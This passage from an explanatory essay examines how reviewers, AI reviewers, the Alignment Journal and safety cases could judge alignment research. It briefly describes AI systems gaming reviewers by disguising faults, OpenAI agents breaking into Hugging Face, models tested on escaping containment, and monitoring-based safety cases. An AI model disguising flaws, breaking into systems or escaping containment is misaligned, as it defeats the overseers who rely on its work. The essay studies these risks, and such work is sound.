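| Papers that both reviewers approve | 52 | 100 |
| Approved papers with a true conclusion | 45 (87%) | 70 (70%) |

The reviewers now agree about everything, but their approval no longer helps a reader judge whether a paper's conclusion is true. Before the training, learning that both had approved a paper raised the probability that its conclusion was true from 45% to 87%. After the training, the probability is 70% whether or not the reader knows their verdict.

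The system's papers are still better overall, since 70 of them have true conclusions, up from 45. That should help a reader who wants ideas to test, but a reader who has to rely on a single approved paper is worse off. That reader would be even worse off if the system sometimes learned to disguise a visible fault instead of fixing it. If it did this in 10 of the 25 papers that had only a visible fault, only 60% of the approved papers would have true conclusions.

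This assumes that training doesn't reduce the faults reviewers miss. A system that learned to be careful in general would make fewer mistakes of both kinds, caught and missed, and approval would remain a good sign of quality. So a developer needs to know whether training teaches the system to be careful or only teaches it what reviewers notice, and she can't learn that from the reviewers' verdicts.

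### AI-written papers

In October 2025, researchers held Agents4Science, a conference where AI systems were the lead authors and also reviewed the papers. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the conference received 253 complete submissions and accepted 48. Human reviewers found some of the work technically correct but lacking in creativity. This may suggest that AI systems can already meet a standard of rigor but have more trouble with importance.

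The submissions also had technical problems. An automatic check flagged at least one possibly invented reference in more than half of them. People had helped with most of the papers. In 23.3% of submissions, but only 14.9% of accepted papers, the authors said that AI had done at least 95% of the work at every stage.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, also found problems with rigor. They took the central questions of two papers under review at NeurIPS and not yet public, and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect that the data given to a model for analyzing tables have changed in character. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its own use of the model, and more for experiments. An author of each original paper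 then graded the result like a conference submission.

| | Personas paper | Tables paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

Both graders rejected the papers, partly because they lacked rigor. Neither paper scored higher for quality than for significance or originality. The agents had used small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, and their conclusions didn't follow from the evidence. In the tables paper, the agent tested a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called this "a huge leap". The agents had also given up too early on better ideas. The one working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled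 on an approach after five.

The agents did all the engineering, though, and their first hypotheses resembled the human authors' own. Kirgis and colleagues also found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a more marketable result.

The agents' response to criticism is more relevant to standards. Each agent could get reviews from outside AI reviewing tools and from a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. When a reviewer challenged the basis of a paper, the agent usually kept its approach, narrowed its claims and added caveats. David Africa, who graded the personas paper, saw the hypotheses grow "narrower and less interesting". Frances described a similar retreat from a challenged premise. A standard based only on rigor would reward an agent for narrowing its claims and adding caveats, even if the paper ended up claiming almost nothing.

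Two papers are a very small sample. Both graders knew an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The team discloses that some of its leading members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The team repeated the tables experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw many of the same failures, and it plans to test newer models.

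People who had spent months on the same question could see the flaws in these papers, but a less expert judge might have missed them. One of the outside tools, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave this recommendation too much weight and cited it in their final reports. If a developer had used that tool to provide the reward, training would have reinforced those drafts.

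### AI systems as reviewers

A developer who wants thousands of verdicts will be tempted to get them from AI reviewers. Kim and colleagues mention that AAAI, a large AI conference, has already had an AI system review all 22,977 submissions to its main track for 2026. If AI reviewers judge soundness as people do but judge importance poorly, a developer could use them for soundness and keep people for importance.

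Several studies suggest this. *Mind the Blind Spots* (2025) compared the weaknesses that AI and human reviewers mention, and found that the AI reviewers concentrated on technical validity and largely overlooked novelty. *NovBench* (2026) reports that models can identify a paper's main claim to novelty but often exaggerate its contribution and miss secondary ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a survey about AAAI's experiment, in which respondents rated the AI reviews above human ones for finding technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasize minor issues, and somewhat more likely to contain technical errors of their own.

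*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compared AI and human ratings of 300 submissions to ICLR, which selects some accepted papers for talks and the rest for posters. Human reviewers had rated the papers chosen for talks higher than those chosen for posters, but none of the three models did. That may partly be a failure to recognize importance, but the citation data from NeurIPS suggest that people may not be very good at ranking the best papers either.

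Kim and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern. Scientists judged 92% of the criticisms from each paper's best human reviewer to be correct, compared with 82% to 86% for three AI reviewers. But they rated the AI reviewers' correct criticisms as more significant, averaging 1.53 to 1.61 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 1.39 for the best human reviewer's. Each AI reviewer was limited to five criticisms, while people could make any number, so the AI reviewers may simply have left out more of the trivial ones.

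These results are compatible because a reviewer can make a significant criticism, such as pointing out a fatal error, without judging whether the paper's topic matters. So AI reviewers could be good at finding serious technical problems and still be poor judges of importance. A more direct test, which none of these studies ran, would have AI and human reviewers rate the same papers separately for soundness and importance, then compare how well they agreed on each.

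Kirgis and colleagues also noticed that the AI reviews of the agents' papers raised many of the faults that the human graders later considered most damaging, including the hand-picked data, but listed them among numerous minor complaints. The agents treated all the complaints as about equally serious. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in up to fifteen rounds of revision. Because both papers were bad, there was no way to tell whether it was judging them well or would have rejected any paper.

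AI reviewers also agree with one another more than human reviewers do. Their agreement can come from shared blind spots, which is a problem if a developer treats them as independent judges. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.49 between the scores of two AI reviewers on a small sample of 60 papers, compared with 0.14 between human reviewers and 0.15 between AI and human reviewers. In Kim and colleagues' study, two AI reviewers made the same criticism about 21% of the time, and two people about 3%.

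An AI judge can be made to resemble human experts more closely. *PaperCritic* (2026) reports that a model's ratings of 226 criticisms agreed with those of three experts slightly better than the experts agreed with each other (0.624 against 0.597). The system it describes then uses similar ratings as a reward to train an AI reviewer. That reviewer is also writing to a standard, so anything the ratings miss could pass to the reviewer, and then to any system it helps to train.

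Reviews of experiments may not be a good guide to how AI systems judge philosophical arguments. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) collected 951 critiques of positions in ethics, decision theory, AI safety and other subjects. They rated each critique for how central the point it attacks is, how strong the critique is, and how much of it is correct. They believe arguments like these are easier to judge than the conclusions they support. If they are right, a developer could train on the ratings without first settling any philosophical question.

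One example is an argument that is supposed to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and the second is that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. A critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three human raters gave this objection almost no credit, because the premise only describes what somebody believes. They much preferred the objection that the second premise is the moral one, since it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. Claude Opus 4 rated the first objection 1.0 out of 1 for correctness and 0.9 for strength, and called the supposed mistake a well-known fallacy.

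This was one of the model's largest errors, and models with greater general ability tended to do better. But Cooper and colleagues warn that their scores may be easy to game. Most of the model-written critiques in the collection are weak, while the team's own long critiques are almost always strong. A judge could therefore score well by recognizing the team's prose style, and a system trained to satisfy that judge might learn to imitate Cooper and Oesterheld's writing without learning to reason like them.

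### Can AI systems learn to do good philosophy?

Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to train agents for tasks that people judge badly. One is to train them on easier tasks and rely on the skill carrying over. The other, scalable oversight, is to help the judges, for example by having two agents debate or by breaking a hard question into smaller ones. They think both have unsolved problems. People can't measure whether a skill has carried over to a task unless they can evaluate that task, and some of the smaller questions will still need difficult judgments.

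*Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest essay by Bentham's Bulldog for the research organization Forethought, is more hopeful and applies versions of both ideas to philosophy. It estimates a roughly 60% chance that people could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions. Evolution selected people for reproduction, not philosophy, but they seem to have acquired some philosophical knowledge. AI systems might acquire more, especially if their developers aim for it.

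One of the essay's proposals is an "escalating ladder", in which philosophers grade AI systems on how well they reason, not on whether they reach conclusions the philosophers like. People can usually recognize better philosophy than they can write, so this should produce systems somewhat better at philosophy than the philosophers. Those systems then grade the next generation, and so on.

The ladder depends on agreement about competence, for which there is little evidence. Even if philosophers do agree, they would be grading skill, and skilled philosophers defend incompatible views. Bentham's Bulldog admits that an ideal Kantian might be as good at philosophy as an ideal utilitarian, in which case the ladder could lead to either view. The reply is that enough competence probably reveals the truth, as it does for biologists who study evolution. But biologists can also check their reasoning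 against fossils and genes. The essay suggests trusting answers that different systems converge on, but their agreement is much weaker evidence if they learned from the same data and graders.

Carl Shulman's proposal, the second, is for developers to train several superintelligent systems to reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuitions or to simplicity. They would then see which does best in mathematics, science and forecasting, where people can check the answers, and ask that one about philosophy. This avoids asking philosophers to judge philosophy, but it can't distinguish between methods that differ only on questions whose answers nobody can check. Suppose one system trusts moral intuitions about particular cases, such as pushing a man off a footbridge, and another trusts general moral principles. If they reason identically about everything else, they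 will get the same scores in physics but may give opposite answers about the footbridge. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that good reasoning might not be enough without the right starting intuitions, but thinks the plan gets about as close as anything can.

Wei Dai is much more worried. He has argued in an online discussion that people do a lot of bad philosophy and often can't recognize good philosophy, citing how many professional philosophers take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Even if a model had learned to do good philosophy from its training data, its developers might not know which philosophers to tell it to imitate. Further training on people's approval could then replace its good reasoning with arguments that merely look good, and the developers might never find out because the arguments would look good to them too.

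Even a two-boxer should accept a version of the example, because many philosophers have the wrong answer to Newcomb's problem whichever answer is right. The example shows that people can study good arguments for years without being persuaded by them. They may still be able to tell a careful argument from a careless one, which is all that the first rung of the ladder requires. Dai's objection is therefore strongest against someone who, like Bentham's Bulldog, expects graders of competence to lead us to the truth.

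Someone else in the discussion suggested that philosophers borrow rules of thumb from fields where people can learn from their mistakes. For example, the idea that a rational person won't accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss came from gambling. On this view, reasoning carries over to philosophy but gets less reliable the further it goes from anything people have tested. Dai doubted that his own work on decision theory had started from any such rule. Another participant thought that an AI system whose real aim was to do what its users meant would work to improve its philosophy and avoid irreversible decisions in the meantime. The problem then becomes how to give the system this aim, which is a large part of what alignment researchers are trying to do.

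Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, agrees that most of the difficulty lies here. He expects sufficiently advanced systems to be capable of good philosophy by default, and worries more about whether they will be disposed to do it. By philosophy he means mainly working out how a concept applies to unfamiliar cases, which AI systems will have to do constantly. He thinks some of these questions may have no objectively correct answer. We would then want the systems to extend our concepts in ways we would endorse on reflection, so he calls the philosophy he wants "human-like" rather than "correct".

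If he is right about that, people's considered agreement would be part of what makes an answer good, and not just a sign that it is true. But different people might endorse different answers even after reflection, and Carlsmith leaves open whose should count. The systems' work would also be harder to check than a forecaster's, because forecasters eventually learn whether they were right, while ethicists can at most learn whether others came to agree with them.

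Carlsmith doesn't think people have to solve all of this before they build advanced AI. A system needs no subtle philosophy to see that it shouldn't kill everyone or lie about its motives, and once people have systems they can trust that far, they can use them to work on the harder questions. He makes an exception for manipulation. Philosophers don't have a good account of where persuasion ends and manipulation begins, and highly capable systems will face the question almost every time they talk to us. They may not be able to settle it by asking people, because a system might know that their answer will depend on how it explains the case. The same problem arises when a system writes a paper for human reviewers.

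## Candidate standards for alignment research

Reviewers need rules for judging a paper, whether a person or an AI system wrote it. The fullest set of rules for alignment research seems to be the acceptance policy of the Alignment Journal, a new academic journal for theoretical and conceptual work. People who have to rely on research need a stricter standard, and OpenAI has proposed borrowing one, the safety case, from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

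### The Alignment Journal's criteria

Jess Riedel of NTT Research and Dan MacKinlay, formerly of Australia's national information technology laboratory, run the journal as managing editors. In their first announcement, *an alignment journal coming soon*, they gave April as the earliest date for submissions. When they announced the journal's board later in 2026, they were inviting papers only from selected authors and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. They don't appear to have announced since then that submissions are open, so it is too early to see how reviewers apply the three criteria:

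- **Correctness.** The paper's claims must be "worthy of belief". Proofs must be true, methods rigorous and arguments sound, and authors must give each caveat the prominence it deserves, in the abstract if necessary.
- **Insight.** The paper must advance a principled understanding of intelligent systems. A better benchmark score isn't enough, but a good synthesis of known results can be.
- **Value.** The paper should be "the most valuable thing to read now for at least some alignment researchers."

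The first criterion combines rigor with correctness. This causes little trouble for theorems, but the journal also covers decision theory and moral philosophy. Philosophers call an argument sound only if its steps are valid and its premises are true, so a one-boxer could not call Lewis's argument sound, however carefully Lewis made it. If every reviewer has to believe a paper's conclusion, the editors will publish very little on questions that divide their reviewers. The editors may instead take "worthy of belief" to mean that a reasonable expert could believe the conclusion, which is close to requiring only rigor. Authors can also get past a strict reviewer by weakening their conclusions, as Frances describes.

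Each submission must make a claim that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. Theorems and impossibility results qualify, and so does "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong". For example, a single counterexample would refute the claim that every system trained in a certain way will resist being switched off whenever it can. But nobody can refute the vaguer claim that advanced AI systems will tend to seek power, because almost anything such a system does is compatible with it.

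Reviewers could plausibly agree on whether a claim is precise enough to be wrong, even if they agree on nothing else. Requiring this precision also deals with one of the flaws on Frances's list, where a conclusion can be read in two ways and the argument supports only the boring reading. But a precise claim may still be impossible to check. Lewis's claim that countless other worlds exist as concretely as ours is precise enough to be wrong, but philosophers have no agreed way to find out whether it is wrong.

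To meet the value criterion, a paper must matter a great deal, but it can matter to very few people. It is not enough that a paper might be useful to someone someday, and the journal leaves papers that are merely correct to preprint servers and soundness-only journals. But a paper that five specialists badly need can pass even if it doesn't interest anyone else in the field. The editors can therefore apply the criterion even though alignment researchers disagree about priorities in polls. They also don't have to forecast a paper's effect on the world. Riedel and MacKinlay wrote in their first announcement that nobody should be too certain of such forecasts.

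However, members of a small group who mostly read each other's work could honestly say that the group's latest paper is the most valuable thing for them to read. The journal also plans to list papers under review so that researchers can volunteer to review them. Riedel, MacKinlay and colleagues argue in *An Alignment Journal* that interested people write more useful reviews. They accept that volunteers will differ from an ordinary reviewer pool, but think the bias is probably smaller than when authors suggest their own reviewers. Still, people who volunteer to review a paper probably already think its topic matters. So if one enthusiast is enough to show that a paper has value, most papers that attract a volunteer will pass.

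The Alignment Journal normally rejects some kinds of work without review, including papers presenting benchmarks or datasets, and training techniques judged mainly by their scores. It would probably decline the study in which AI agents reduced ten alignment failures, and a paper that only introduced a new set of models for Marks's audits. Machine learning conferences already publish such work. The journal is therefore writing standards mostly for research with the fewest agreed checks.

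Even so, its founders worry about looking unrigorous. When a reader asked whether the journal would accept very abstract, speculative philosophy, Riedel replied that it was risky for a new technical journal to publish work judged by less objective criteria. "Even a slight perception of softness could hurt us in the beginning," he wrote. He added that importance is subjective even in pure mathematics, although people don't see it that way. His caution is much like the preference for hard research that Akerlof complains about in economics, except that Riedel knows he may be giving in to it. He also said there would be no point in starting a journal that excluded the work that matters, and asked for examples of philosophy papers it should publish.

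A board of eight senior editors will set editorial policy by consensus. One is Vanessa Kosoy, a former research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Christiano, whom Yudkowsky named in his complaint about ten years of arguing over whom to believe, is on a separate advisory board that doesn't normally handle papers. If people with such different views of alignment can apply the same criteria to the same papers, that will be some of the first direct evidence that the field shares a standard.

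### Reviewer abstracts

Journals usually publish only the verdict on a paper, so readers learn little about what the reviewers found. The Alignment Journal plans to print a "reviewer abstract" beside the authors' abstract. One of the reviewers will write one to three paragraphs on the paper's strengths, weaknesses, caveats and relation to earlier work, and on who is likely to find it worth reading.

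The organizers of a series of alignment conferences called ILIAD have already tried this. *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025) describes their first attempt at peer review, which did not include reviewer abstracts. They took more than eight months to publish nine papers. They assigned papers to reviewers at random, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise, and the organizers found it harder than expected to keep a consistent standard.

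Reviewers for the second conference, ODYSSEY, in August 2025, could earn $200 for a useful report or $400 for an excellent one, and another $100 for writing the reviewer abstract. Abstract writers were told not to give an overall verdict. If something was weak, they had to explain what was wrong with it so that readers could judge for themselves.

One of the papers was about updateless decision theory, which is related to the theory in the paper Schwarz refereed. Its author, Demski, defines what makes a decision problem "fair" and proves that, under certain conditions, an agent that follows the theory will never strictly prefer to modify itself. In the reviewer abstract, Daniel Herrmann warns that the theorems depend on strong assumptions. He also says that Demski's way of telling agents apart suits updateless theories better than their rivals, which makes the framework less useful for choosing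 between them. He recommends the paper to people interested in the theory or in how to evaluate decision theories. Herrmann describes the disputed assumptions without saying whether he accepts them, so a two-boxer could use the abstract as easily as a one-boxer.

The organizers had worried that authors and reviewers would quarrel over the wording, but there was very little conflict. This suggests that authors will tolerate public criticism, at least when the alternative is to withdraw a paper that the editors have already accepted. It doesn't show that the abstracts helped readers choose papers, or that another reviewer would have written a similar abstract. Riedel and colleagues published three examples, but chose them to show how useful the format can be.

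Reviewer abstracts can also hide disagreement. The reviewer who writes the abstract can draw on the other reviewers' reports but doesn't have to mention that one of them thought the conclusion was false. Since authors can withdraw a paper if they dislike the abstract, editors will look for wording that everyone will accept. Riedel and colleagues considered having editors write the abstracts, because an editor might be more neutral, but decided against it, partly because the editors are unpaid and know each paper less well.

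They are also reluctant to publish numerical ratings, such as reviewers' average scores, which might make peer review look more precise than it is. That worry is reasonable for averages but doesn't apply to ranges. If three reviewers put the chance that a conclusion is true at 20%, 40% and 70%, readers can see that the estimates are imprecise.

The journal expects to pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 per paper, more than ODYSSEY did. Riedel and colleagues mention a scheme in which each reviewer's share of the money would depend on the other reviewers' opinion of their review. This could make reviewers more careful, but it would also pay them to agree with one another, so their agreement would be weaker evidence about the paper.

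### The journal's plans for AI

Authors and reviewers may use AI as much as they like, but they remain responsible for what they submit. The journal's team thinks a ban would be impossible to enforce, and expects alignment researchers to find good uses for AI without encouragement. For now, the editors intend to reject low-quality AI-written papers by hand. They may look more closely at a paper if software flags its text as AI-generated, but they won't reject it for that alone.

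The team's first priority is a tool that flags mistakes before a paper goes to reviewers. It is for mistakes an editor can confirm by reading a paragraph or two, such as false statements, mathematical errors, unreliable inferences and missing replies to standard objections. If the tool proves accurate, the journal may automatically return flagged papers to their authors to fix. This is a sensible use of AI, because people can check each complaint without trusting the system's opinion of the paper. But, as Wentworth pointed out, if the tool reports that nothing is missing, an editor can't check that in the same way.

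The journal may also buy a detailed AI review of each paper, which costs about $30 to $50. Reviewers would see it only after submitting their own first reports, so that it doesn't influence those reports.

The team is also interested in a proposal to use AI as an arbitrator, where the author and the reviewer would each try to convince the AI instead of each other. The team expects this to work much better for disputes about facts than for disputes about importance, which often depend on "taste" that people find hard to put into words. If so, AI could help the journal apply its correctness criterion well before it could help much with value.

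### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Someone who approves a safety case has to believe its conclusion, unlike a journal editor who accepts a paper.

OpenAI proposed a similar requirement for training on September 28, 2026, about two months after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that "an aspirational north star". It says AI developers will struggle to match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

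The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* groups the proposed safeguards under alignment training, containment and monitoring. For example, developers should avoid rewarding models for exploiting flaws in tests, keep records that nobody can alter, and run a live monitor that can pause training. The safeguards cover training but not the use of a finished model.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before each new stage, from research to employee use to release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them. These reviewers all belong to OpenAI or its foundation, so outsiders have less reason to trust their agreement than agreement among independent experts. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently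 Aligned*, the blogger Zvi wasn't sure that OpenAI's September proposals would be enough, but thought they would be far better than current practice if the company fully carried them out. He also reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027.

Reviewers of a safety case can all see that its question is important, but they still have to agree on how much risk is acceptable. Two reviewers could both put the chance of a disaster at 1%, and one could approve the system while the other rejected it. Someone should therefore set the acceptable level of risk before the review starts.

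Reviewers also have to believe a whole chain of claims. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) lists four that a developer would have to defend after training a system by having AI debaters argue in front of human judges:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, where neither could do much better by changing its strategy.
2. Near an equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
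3. The error rate stays below a set limit during deployment, although training continues.
4. A system with an error rate below that limit cannot cause unacceptable outcomes.

A reviewer who is 90% sure of each claim, given the ones before it, should be only about 66% sure of all four (0.9⁴).

Counting votes on each claim can also give the wrong result. Suppose three reviewers each reject exactly one claim, and no two reject the same one. Each claim then has the support of at least two reviewers, but no reviewer accepts the whole case. A developer who took a majority vote on each claim would approve the system even though every reviewer thinks the case for its safety fails. She should also ask the reviewers for their verdicts on the conclusion. The separate votes are still useful because they show her where to look for more evidence.

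The debate case also assumes that human judges reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions they are given. This assumption is false for the tasks that Bowkis and colleagues call hard to supervise, no matter how closely the judges agree.

Reviewers should find it easier to agree about containment. During training, when OpenAI can't yet fully rely on a model's alignment, it depends more on isolating and monitoring the model. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out. Reviewers can agree on whether any succeeded, though not on whether there is an escape route that none tried. Released models have access to much more, so OpenAI depends more on their alignment. A safety case for releasing a model is therefore likely to be harder to agree on than one for training it.

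### One paper under four rules

Suppose an AI system writes a conceptual paper arguing that any model capable of scheming must contain a lasting representation of itself as an agent with goals. If this is true, a developer who looks for such a representation in a model and finds none has strong evidence that the model isn't scheming. Three reviewers score the paper:

| | Rigor | Chance the conclusion is true | Importance |
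|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | 4 out of 5 | 70% | 5 out of 5 |
| Second reviewer | 4 out of 5 | 40% | 2 out of 5 |
| Third reviewer | 4 out of 5 | 20% | 1 out of 5 |

The first reviewer builds tools that search for such representations. The second doubts that any tool could find one, and the third thinks people who misuse AI are a much greater danger than scheming models. None of them has to be careless to give these scores, but the paper's fate depends entirely on the rule:

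| Rule | Verdict | Most natural use |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone rates rigor at least 4 | Accept | Publishing, or rewarding an AI system |
| Mean importance is at least 3 | Reject (the mean is 2.7) | Funding work for a shared purpose |
| At least one reviewer rates importance 5 | Accept | Funding long shots |
| Everyone gives the conclusion at least 60% | Reject | Relying on the result |

The rule about rigor suits a journal because readers can argue about the conclusion themselves. But an equally careful paper for the opposite conclusion would also pass, and AI systems can write both very quickly. Readers would soon have more papers than they could read, which is a good reason for the Alignment Journal to have a value criterion as well. The first reviewer's 5 would probably satisfy that criterion. Whether the paper also met the correctness criterion would depend on whether the editors wanted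 all three reviewers to believe the paper.

A developer training an AI system might choose the same rule, since these reviewers agree only on rigor. The main objection is that a system trained on their verdicts may learn to avoid only the faults they notice. It would also receive the same reward for defending a false conclusion as a true one, if it argued both equally well.

Mean importance suits a funder who wants to spend a group's money on its common priorities. But these reviewers had different purposes in mind, so the mean doesn't measure the paper's importance for any one purpose. If the funder had asked how much the result would help people detect scheming, the third reviewer might have given it a 4, which would have raised the mean to 3.7. The rule also favors papers that no reviewer scores low. A paper with three scores of 3 would pass, while this one fails even though one reviewer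 gave it the top score.

A funder who wants to back unusual ideas might prefer to approve any proposal that at least one reviewer gives a 5. But then a proposal's chances depend on how many people read it. If each reviewer independently gives a 5 to one proposal in ten, three reviewers will approve about 27% of proposals and ten reviewers about 65%. The funder could limit this by letting each reviewer give only one 5 a year. As a reward for an AI system, this rule would be worse than the others, because the system would only have to learn to impress the most impressionable reviewer.

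The last rule suits the developer who wants to rely on the paper when deciding whether to release a model, because it keeps her from acting on a conclusion that two of her three reviewers think is probably false. But even if all three had given it 60%, they could have relied on the same mistaken assumption, and 60% may be far too low for her decision. Suppose she gains 1 by relying on the paper if it is right and loses 20 if it is wrong. She should rely on it only if the chance that it is right is above 20/21, or about 95%. Suppose she could instead spend 1 on an experiment that would be worth 10 if the conclusion is true and nothing otherwise. The experiment is worthwhile if the chance that the conclusion is true is above 10%.

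All three reviewers' estimates fall between those two thresholds. If they accept her figures for the costs and benefits, they can agree that she should run the experiment and not yet rely on the paper, even though they disagree about whether it is right.
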